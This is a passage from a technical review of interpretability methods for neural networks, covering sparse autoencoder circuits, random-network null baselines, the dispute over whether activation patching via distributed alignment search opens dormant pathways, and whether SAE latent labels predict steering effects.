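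These counts are biased in favour of the SAEs because their circuits could include error nodes, which carry whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct (1–15% of the variance). An error node is an entire vector, so it is unfair to count it as one unit, like a single neuron, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits' best performance fell severely.

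The neurons were also a weak baseline. Marks and colleagues used coordinates of the attention and MLP output vectors, and nothing in the architecture singles out those coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B using neurons inside the MLP, where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores and closed the gap with SAEs. Because the models differ, this does not overturn the result for Pythia-70M, but it undermines the general claim that neurons are a poor basis for finding small circuits.

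Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested features that occupy a plane. They found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and asked whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The models answered 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and did much better on the equivalent questions about months. The intervention had three steps:

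1. Reduce the activation at the day's token to its top five principal components, and fit a linear map from these to a circle, with day $\alpha$ at $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$.
2. Move the activation to the point on the circle for another day.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, patching the circle shifted the answer almost as much as patching the whole state, and usually more than patching all five principal components. This does not show that the circle's directions are better than the principal components. The circle lies within those five components, so the PCA patch also carried the new day's position on the circle. But the PCA patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, so other traces of the original day could pull the answer back, while the circle patch averaged those traces out.

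Engels and colleagues' comparison between layers is more telling. They found a second version of the circle by clustering the decoder directions of an SAE trained on layer 8 of Mistral. They scored each patch by the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8, the simpler method of fitting a circle directly did slightly better, scoring −2.58 against −2.01 for the SAE's circle. When they applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the fitted circle scored 0.03 and the SAE's scored −2.32, so only the SAE's plane carried over to the other layer.

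Comparison directions can also narrow down what a feature represents. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards the next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B part of the way from one day to the next, and the hour it predicted for an event hardly changed. Steering the same distance off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The circle affects which day the model represents, but the time of day seems to be represented elsewhere.

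### Null hypotheses and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and should test each finding against an explicit null hypothesis. The experimenter chooses a system that lacks the mechanism in question, runs the whole analysis on $B$ random versions of it, and computes

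$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ the score on the $b$th random version. The same formula works for steering if the random versions are comparison directions. In Luo and colleagues' study, 4 of the 320 sign-flipped directions beat the tested one, which gives $\hat p = 5/321 \approx 0.016$. They had set their threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the tested direction failed that comparison, while it passed the other two.

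The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they score significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech passed this second test only at the middle layers. Layers that fail it may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words, and survives a pass through random layers. Beating random weights is evidence that training added something, which is a narrower claim than that the information is there. Other nulls test other explanations, for example by randomising a single block of the network, rotating its activations or shuffling the labels.

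Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs by training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described what activated each latent, and they scored each description by how well it picked out the tokens on which the latent fired. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

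In the trained networks, though, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues compared descriptions and reconstructions but not the effects of interventions, and a random network has no competent behaviour for an ablation to disrupt. A causal version of the test would insert the random network's dictionary into the trained network. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random decoders come close to this, since their encoders can adapt to the trained network.

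### When the baseline has found the feature too

Heap and colleagues also raise a possible defence of SAEs. A random network may preserve much of the sparse structure of text, so an SAE trained on it could be correctly describing the simple things the network does. More generally, a baseline may succeed because it has found the same feature as the method it is compared with. Tigges and colleagues' probe and difference-of-means directions for sentiment were almost identical, so neither could have beaten the other by much, and a tie would not have shown that both had failed.

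Luo and colleagues' results show that even a supposedly random control can retain much of the tested direction. They flipped the signs of prompt pairs at random, which does not reliably remove the original direction, and a quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. The four that outperformed it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93, so they are closer to rediscoveries of the direction than to counterexamples. Across the whole group, similarity to the tested direction was strongly correlated with the size of the effect (0.94). Luo and colleagues still count the test as failed, but recommend that researchers publish the similarities alongside the p-value.

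Two directions can also have equal effects on the output without being similar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that copies its input $X$ to two internal variables, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. When $X = 0$, setting either variable to 1 changes the output to 1, so neither intervention has a larger effect than the other, even though the system uses both variables.

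If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature affects behaviour only as much as a nearby direction, or as a direction that reaches the same output by another route, the network may still use the feature's direction. But the result weakens the claim that only an SAE could have found a cause of the behaviour. A larger effect from distributed alignment search (DAS) is also inconclusive by itself, because DAS may produce it through a dormant pathway, which the network does not normally use.

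## The view that the effect must come from the network's own computation

A dormant pathway is a route to the output that stays inactive on ordinary inputs but still works if something, such as an intervention, activates it. A direction that activates one during an intervention has a real and repeatable effect, probably much larger than that of most random directions, so it can meet the criteria of both previous views. On the third view, a feature should also explain what the network does when nobody intervenes, so its effect should run through a computation that the network performs anyway.

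Makelov and colleagues made the best-known argument for this view, and Wu and colleagues disputed it in their reply. Much of the exchange concerns a network with three hidden units, which is small enough to check by hand.

### How a patch can switch on a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction may not carry a concept from input to output even if two inputs differ along it and later layers respond to it, because the difference and the response can come from different components of the direction.

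Let $u$ be a unit vector along which activity varies with the concept, but which has no influence on the output whatever value it takes. They call such a direction causally disconnected. Let $v$ be a perpendicular unit vector that is dormant: ordinary inputs hardly differ along it, so swapping their values does almost nothing, but an unusual value would change the output. Patching along $u$ or $v$ alone has little or no effect. Now patch from input A into input B along the mixture $d = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. If A and B do not differ along $v$, the result is

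$$h'_B = h_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[u \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big]\,(u + v)$$

Half of the difference along $u$ ends up along $v$, where it affects the output. If $d$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with $u$, the fraction transferred is $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45°, where it equals one half. A method that searches for the biggest effect, as DAS does, therefore favours this kind of mixture.

### A network with three hidden units

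Makelov and colleagues' example network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $h = (x, 0, x)$ and applies the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$:

$$y = 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The first unit copies the input but does not affect the output. The second unit has the largest output weight but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it to the output.

Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch from a run on $x' = 5$. The hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Their projections on $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

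$$\frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2, 0)$$

The hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. But the third unit, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. The remaining 4 in the output comes from the second unit, which is zero in every normal run.

| Patched direction | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
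| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The same calculation works for any pair of inputs, so the mixed direction would get a perfect score however many pairs we tested. The size of its effect doesn't reveal the problem either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that it equals the effect of replacing the whole hidden state.

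### The null-space test

Makelov and colleagues therefore proposed a test that looks inside the direction. The hidden units of an MLP affect the rest of a transformer only through one matrix, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. Directions that this matrix maps to zero form its null space, and activity along them cannot reach the output. The perpendicular directions form its row space. Any direction splits into two parts,

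$$d = d_{\mathrm{null}} + d_{\mathrm{row}}$$

and the test consists of patching along $d_{\mathrm{row}}$ alone. If the effect survives, the patch did not need the disconnected part. If the effect collapses, the patch was using variation in the null space to drive a part that ordinarily varies little.

They applied the test to GPT-2 Small on indirect-object identification, a task in which a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of their names, and the model has to give the other name. Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads, called name movers, use the signal to pick out the other name and copy it. The layer-8 MLP sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

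Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn two directions for the order of the names, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not occur in training. In the table, a 100% cut in the logit difference would make the two names' logits equal on average, and a negative cut means that the patch widened the difference in favour of the right name.

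| What they patched | Cut in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching along the MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but most of that effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part. The null-space part and the remaining row-space part had similar lengths (about 0.65 and 0.75), close to the equal mixture that the argument predicts. The MLP's output depended only weakly on the order of the names in normal runs, but strongly after the patch. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP had the same problem. Patching it cut the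 logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% once Makelov and colleagues split its basis vectors into null-space and row-space parts and patched them all.

Their most telling experiment used an MLP with random weights. They trained a direction on its hidden units, measured how much patching that direction changed the random MLP's output, and added the change to the real MLP's output. This cut the logit difference by more than the original direction had. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in the real MLP is not evidence that the real MLP has learned anything about them.

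The MLP reads the residual stream, which already contains the signal about name order, so some direction among its 3,072 hidden units is likely to vary with that signal. The output matrix has only 768 outputs, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for this variation to have no effect on the MLP's output. The matrix also has full rank, so some pattern of hidden activity would write to the direction that the name movers read. Combining these two components gives the mixed direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a network, whether or not the network uses those MLPs for the task.

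### The residual-stream direction that they accept

The direction in the residual stream did much better, although the test is less clean there because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore replaced the row space with the subspace that three name movers read to compute their attention, which covers 192 of the 768 dimensions. Removing the part of the direction outside this subspace lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

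They also had evidence about what writes to the direction and what reads from it. The only attention heads that wrote different amounts along it depending on the order of the names were the four that Wang and colleagues had identified. To check what reads from it, they computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. This evidence is more persuasive than the flip rate alone because it connects the direction to heads that Wang and colleagues had found by other means.

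Another reason Makelov and colleagues give for patching in the residual stream is that every update at a token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch at that position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and defends its patching results partly on the grounds that they come from the residual stream and that its method looks for independent subspaces instead of large effects. Patching there does not guarantee a faithful direction, though. The formula for the mixture applies to any vector space, and even the accepted direction had a larger effect than patching the entire residual stream.

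### Changing facts in layers that may not store them

Makelov and colleagues' second case was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They took 40 pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly, such as the locations of two landmarks, and trained a DAS direction for each pair in the MLPs of various layers. Patching the direction often made the model output the other fact's answer. Patching only the direction's row-space part did not have this effect, and neither did patching the whole MLP activation.

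The result has a bearing on model editing. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to $W_{\mathrm{out}}$:

$$W'_{\mathrm{out}} = W_{\mathrm{out}} + a\,b^\top$$

The rank-one edit responds to the hidden activity along $b$ and writes a multiple of $a$ to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one direction in an MLP, some rank-one edit changes the MLP's output at the patched token in exactly the same way. They also closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by removing activity along a suitable vector. When they removed that vector's null-space part, the score for how far the edit raised the new answer's probability fell below 0.001, where 1 is the maximum.

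This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that do not seem to store it. If an edit can open a dormant pathway, it can change the fact even when the edited layer does not store it. The edit is still a valid way to change the model, but its success does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

### Does the test reject good directions?

Wu and colleagues turned the null-space test on the third unit of the toy network, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct one. The network has only one output, so its row space is the line through $(0, 2, 1)$, and the row-space part of $(0, 0, 1)$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along this part adds

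$$0.8 \cdot (0,\, 0.4,\, 0.2) = (0,\, 0.32,\, 0.16)$$

and the output is $1 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.8$ instead of 5. Four-fifths of the effect has gone, so by this test the correct direction is an illusion too.

But $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is not a unit vector, and the patching formula assumes one. A short vector weakens the patch twice, first when we read the difference between the inputs and again when we write it back. With the vector rescaled to length one, the patch adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ and the output returns to 5. The mixed direction behaves in much the same way:

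| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept does worse on the test than the one they reject. With rescaling, both directions pass, because in a network with one output, the rescaled row-space component is the same, up to sign, for every direction that has one. The toy network illustrates the problem well, but the null-space test cannot detect it there.

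Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the parts, and say that this would make the apparent illusion even larger. In this example, rescaling removes the apparent illusion. The footnote also means that Wu and colleagues' objection does not carry over directly to GPT-2. The row space there has 768 dimensions, so different directions can have different row-space parts, and the MLP direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% even with rescaling.

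Their more general objection is that a faithful direction may well have a null-space part. Ordinary inputs move the toy network's hidden state along $(1, 0, 1)$, which lies partly in the null space, and most networks will have similar movements. This is right, so a large null-space part is not suspicious in itself. However, the rescaled test can allow for it. If a direction points exactly along the difference between two MLP activations, patching its rescaled row-space part between them gives the same MLP output as patching the whole direction.

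### How much a flip rate of 4% can show

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP results need explaining. Patching in the MLP flipped between 0 and 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 Small gets right about 92% of the time. These rates are far below the ones they had reached on Alpaca. They read even 4.2% as a sign that DAS failed to find any relevant structure in the MLP, so in their view its results were not misleading.

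They distrust the logit difference because it can change a great deal while behaviour stays the same. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model is about as undecided as before. GPT-2 Small, however, favoured the right name by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. Cutting that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share the work of writing and reading the signal, so a single component can matter without flipping many answers.

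Wu and colleagues' own replication supports them on this point. When they trained a DAS direction on each layer-8 attention head separately, every head scored 0%. Yet the attention block as a whole scored about 48%, and the score fell most when they left out heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had linked to the signal. A flip rate near zero for one component is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

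The objection is stronger against the factual-recall experiment, where each direction came from a single pair of facts and so may not generalise. The experiment still shows that a patch can change a fact through a disconnected part, but not that DAS would find such a direction after training on many facts.

### What remains of the word "illusion"

The two teams agree about most of the facts. Wu and colleagues' replication reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. Neither team thinks GPT-2 Small relies on the layer-8 MLP for the order of the names, and both expect directions like the one found there to be common. Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS, is an author of both the reply and the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. The published version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

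They also agree that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues show this themselves by rotating the hidden layer so that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes the first axis. The hidden state is then about $(0.71x, -1.22x, 0)$ and the output weights are $(1.41, 0, 1.73)$. In these axes, the supposedly illusory direction carries the input to the output, and the original third unit is a mixture of a disconnected axis and a dormant one.

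Wu and colleagues accept more than one answer to the question of which direction the network really uses. They compare the network to the formula $x - x + x$, which copies its input in two different ways. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output from 1 to 5, while patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it to −3, so the hidden layer can be read as containing two signals that cancel. Wu and colleagues would count any solid examples found in language models as evidence of latent causal structure.

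Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out for any particular MLP. But they find it hard to believe that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains strong signals that happen to cancel, especially when random weights produce the same result. They also argue that a transformer allows less freedom in choosing the axes, since the equivalent rotation would have to mix MLP units with the residual stream. Attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions, so an explanation that mixes them would be harder to justify.

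More recent work has narrowed the disagreement. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an unnatural activation undermines an experiment depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Christopher Potts, another author of the reply, is also an author of this paper. Their example is a small network that answers "A" whenever any of its three hidden units is active. Real class-A inputs activate only the first or second unit. When they added the difference between the class averages to one class-B input, the answer changed to "A", but through the third unit, which no natural input activates. In an extended version of the network, adding the same difference gave "A" in some contexts and "C" in others where the context alone would not have produced "C". A dormant pathway can therefore make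 a direction unreliable outside the conditions of the test.

Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise treat the word as a matter of interpretation, which can't be settled by measuring the size of an effect. The dormant pathway is no objection to the claim that patching the MLP direction pushes GPT-2 Small towards the wrong name, because the patch does have that effect. But the experiments count heavily against the stronger claim that GPT-2 Small normally uses this direction to keep track of the order of the names.

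## Whether a feature's match or label predicts its effect

All three views call for interventions, but an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to study each one closely. Researchers usually shortlist latents by quicker measures: how closely the decoder direction matches a known direction, what text activates the latent, or how clear its label is. If these measures predicted the effect of an intervention well enough, they could even replace the intervention. One reason to doubt that they do is that few of the latents best aligned with Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe had much influence on the model's answers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a latent's description and its role in the model's computation as separate claims that need different evidence.

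### A network whose true features are known

The question is easiest to study in a network built from chosen features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained one on inputs $x$ with 32 entries, each of which is a true feature. An entry is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the input into eight coordinates and then tries to rebuild it:

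$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The training loss weighted some features more than others, and the network learned to represent the 22 most important and drop the other 10.

Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on $h$. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A common criterion counts a feature as recovered if some decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The SAE with $k=4$ recovered all 22 features, but the one with $k=13$ recovered only about 11% of them, so Bal used it as a deliberately degraded comparison.

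Bal matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder direction and ran two tests:

1. Ablation: present the feature alone, set the latent to zero, and divide the drop in that feature's output by the average change in all the other outputs.
2. Steering: present inputs without the feature, set the latent to a fixed value, and divide the rise in the feature's output in the same way.

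A ratio near 1 means that the intervention affects the feature no more than anything else. The median ablation ratio was 169 in the good SAE and zero in the degraded one. In 17 of the degraded SAE's 22 pairs, the latent fired on none of 500 inputs that contained the feature, so ablating it could not change anything. Bal calls these latents causally inert. The good SAE also had two inert latents, both with a cosine above 0.9999.

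The abstract gives the 17 of 22, or 77%, as a share of recovered features, which is misleading. Only one of the 17 matches reached the 0.90 threshold, with a cosine of 0.92. The other 16 were poor matches to begin with. Bal later repeated the experiment with settings that make training exactly reproducible, and the results are a better guide:

| | Good SAE ($k=4$) | Degraded SAE ($k=13$) |
|---|---|---|
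| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation ratio | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering ratio | 38 | 17 |

The inert shares are therefore 9% and 17%. But the "degraded" SAE recovered most of the features under the new settings, which Bal attributes to those settings producing different weights. With one training run per SAE and a shift this large, neither percentage is strong evidence about SAEs in general.

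Cosine similarity was still informative. Among latents that fired, its correlation with the logarithm of the ablation ratio was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one. Researchers most need a warning when an SAE is poor, but cosine similarity is less reliable there than in a good SAE, where it is a reasonable way to rank candidates.

### How a latent can steer without ever firing

All five inert matches in the second run have the same explanation. When two features rarely occur together, a network can store them in opposite directions along one axis. Ignore the other coordinates and let feature 1 point towards $+1$ and feature 8 towards $-1$. Suppose a latent has an encoder weight and a decoder weight of 1. If each feature appears alone at strength 0.8, then

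$$\text{feature 1:}\quad h = 0.8, \quad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8) = 0.8$$
$$\text{feature 8:}\quad h = -0.8, \quad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$$

Ignoring the sign, the decoder direction matches both features perfectly. But the latent fires only for feature 1, so ablating it has no effect when feature 8 is present.

If an input has neither feature and we set the latent to $-1$, the decoder writes $h = -1$. Without the bias, the output for feature 8 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1 \cdot -1) = 1$, so steering has switched on feature 8 through a latent that never fires for it.

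Bal therefore separates read-inertness, where the latent does not fire when the feature is present, from write-inertness, where steering along the latent's direction does not move the feature. The five latents were read-inert for the opposed features, yet their steering ratios of 143 to 310 were among the highest in the study. A latent that works for monitoring a concept may not work for steering it, and vice versa. The latents can't take negative values by themselves, though, so the steering results are evidence about their directions and not about what the latents normally represent.

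A latent can also be read-inert because it repeatedly fails to rank among the $k$ latents selected. Bal thinks this caused most of the 17 failures in the first degraded SAE.

I would not conclude from the opposed pairs that a good SAE fails to represent these features.

The matching rule picks the latent with the largest absolute cosine, so it would choose one at 0.9997 over a second latent pointing the opposite way at 0.9990. With 128 latents for 22 features, the dictionary has plenty of room for such a second latent. Researchers can guard against this by also finding the best match with a positive cosine. They can also count how often the matched latent fires when the concept is present, which takes only one pass through the encoder.

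### A small test in GPT-2

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. A real model has no list of true features, so for each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and astronomy, Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and then used the difference of means as the concept's direction. Even with the cosine threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent. One of the seven latents never fired at the last token, the only position Bal examined.

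The test shows that an inert match can occur in a real dictionary, but it gives no useful estimate of how often, because one in seven (14%) has an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 58%. The median ablation ratio was 1.6, with an interval of 0.05 to 5.3, so it is unclear whether these latents affect their own concept more than the others. The directions are also doubtful, because a single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That latent may respond to several topics, or the eight directions may share something unrelated to their topics. Cosines can't distinguish between these explanations.

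### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

A latent that fires on a concept may not affect the output either. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) measured firing and effect separately. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, a method called the logit lens, and listed the 20 tokens the direction most favours. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list.

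The output score comes from an intervention. They ran the model on "In my experience,", strongly amplified the latent, and computed

$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{after}} - P_{\mathrm{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that amplifying the latent makes the model almost certain to produce that token.

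Among 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no obvious effect, and amplifying it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent text about hair.

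Choosing latents by output score improved steering. Without a filter, generated texts contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. Keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size did no better than the full set. Part of the gain came from keeping a larger share of latents from later layers, where the average was about 0.8 before filtering.

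On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, filtering latents at a threshold of 0.1 raised the mean from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe comes from comparing their filtered latents with the lower scores reported in the AxBench paper. The filter also drops a concept whenever its latent fails the threshold, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts.

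The output score works partly because it is itself a small steering experiment that tests for the same tokens. Its success supports screening latents with a quick intervention, but not predicting their effects without one. A low score doesn't rule out an effect, since a latent in a middle layer may act through later layers and change tokens that are not on its list. A latent may also need two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of what amplifying it does. *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores descriptions separately on how well they predict each.

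### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Interpretability may still be a useful guide on average. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a latent's description predicts which texts activate it, then compared each SAE's average interpretability score with its steering score on AxBench.

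Kendall's rank correlation between SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups, though each group had only 15 SAEs.

This correlation is between dictionaries, so it gives a weak reason to prefer an interpretable SAE but doesn't show whether the most interpretable latents within it steer best.

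Wang and colleagues also selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, whatever those tokens were. This raised steering scores by 13–41% over selection by output score, although they tried several subsets and kept the best for each SAE. An SAE's interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.069) with its percentage improvement from selection. They take this to suggest that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering latents. But an SAE that starts with a low score has more room to improve, so the percentage improvement does not test that directly.

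Activation statistics can also be a poor guide to which latents steer well. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between examples with and without a target behaviour, then replaced the lower-ranked half with random picks from further down the ranking. Some of these partly random sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the original 100.

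An SAE may split one concept among several similar latents, only some of which rank highly. When Liu and colleagues added latents whose directions resembled those of top-ranked ones, the average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, though only by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. Similar directions are therefore worth testing, even if their activation statistics are weak.

### One latent, many effects

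A single steering test assumes that a latent does roughly the same thing everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, checked this in three SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ablated a latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in all the logits each time. After scaling each change to a unit vector $v_i$, they computed the average similarity between contexts:

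$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If the latent always changes the logits in the same direction, $C$ is close to 1. If it helps the model copy "apple" in one context and "car" in another, the two changes may be nearly perpendicular, which brings $C$ towards 0.

They looked at latents that help the model recall a city's country and latents that are active across tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt. Only three of the 239 task latents had one consistent effect direction. Among country latents with enough data, the counts were 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three SAEs. Country latents more often had effects confined to a few directions, in 14% to 36% of cases.

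The inconsistent latents can still have a large effect on the model's behaviour. In one task, the model had to find trigger words and give the label that the prompt assigned to them. Ablating nine latents together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. An output score based on one prompt and a fixed list of tokens could easily miss such latents. A better test would vary the prompt and check whether the model still gives the right label, whichever token that is.

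The counts come from one model and one layer, and they depend on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose for calling an effect consistent. Many latents, including 159 of the 239, fitted none of their categories. Also, because every change is scaled to length one, contexts where the latent hardly matters count as much as those where it matters most.

### The same latent with two different outputs

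A latent's effect also depends on which output the experimenter measures. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a transformer that uses flashes of light in the Antarctic ice to work out where neutrinos came from. It condenses each event into 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head computes the direction from these numbers alone, so no information can bypass an intervention on them.

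One of the SAE's 1,024 latents fires on bright events with little noise. It distinguished them from dim, noisy events with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was still 0.79 after the researchers matched the events on brightness, number of pulses and other properties. But ablating this latent increased the error in the predicted direction by only 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for latents that fire about as often. By comparison, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the prediction by 56°. Ablating 194 related latents together made no real difference either, so redundancy among them probably doesn't explain the small effect.

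The researchers then trained new dictionaries to preserve the direction head's output. Two of them contained no latent for bright, clean events. Two others, which they also trained to reconstruct the activations, contained one, but it did not affect the direction.

One latent with no clear meaning had a large effect. Ablating it increased the error by 11° to 15°. Its average activity rose with brightness, but it did not reliably separate bright events from dim ones, so a shortlist of readable latents would have left it out. Raising its activity also increased the error, so it may keep the 256 numbers within a range that the direction head can handle.

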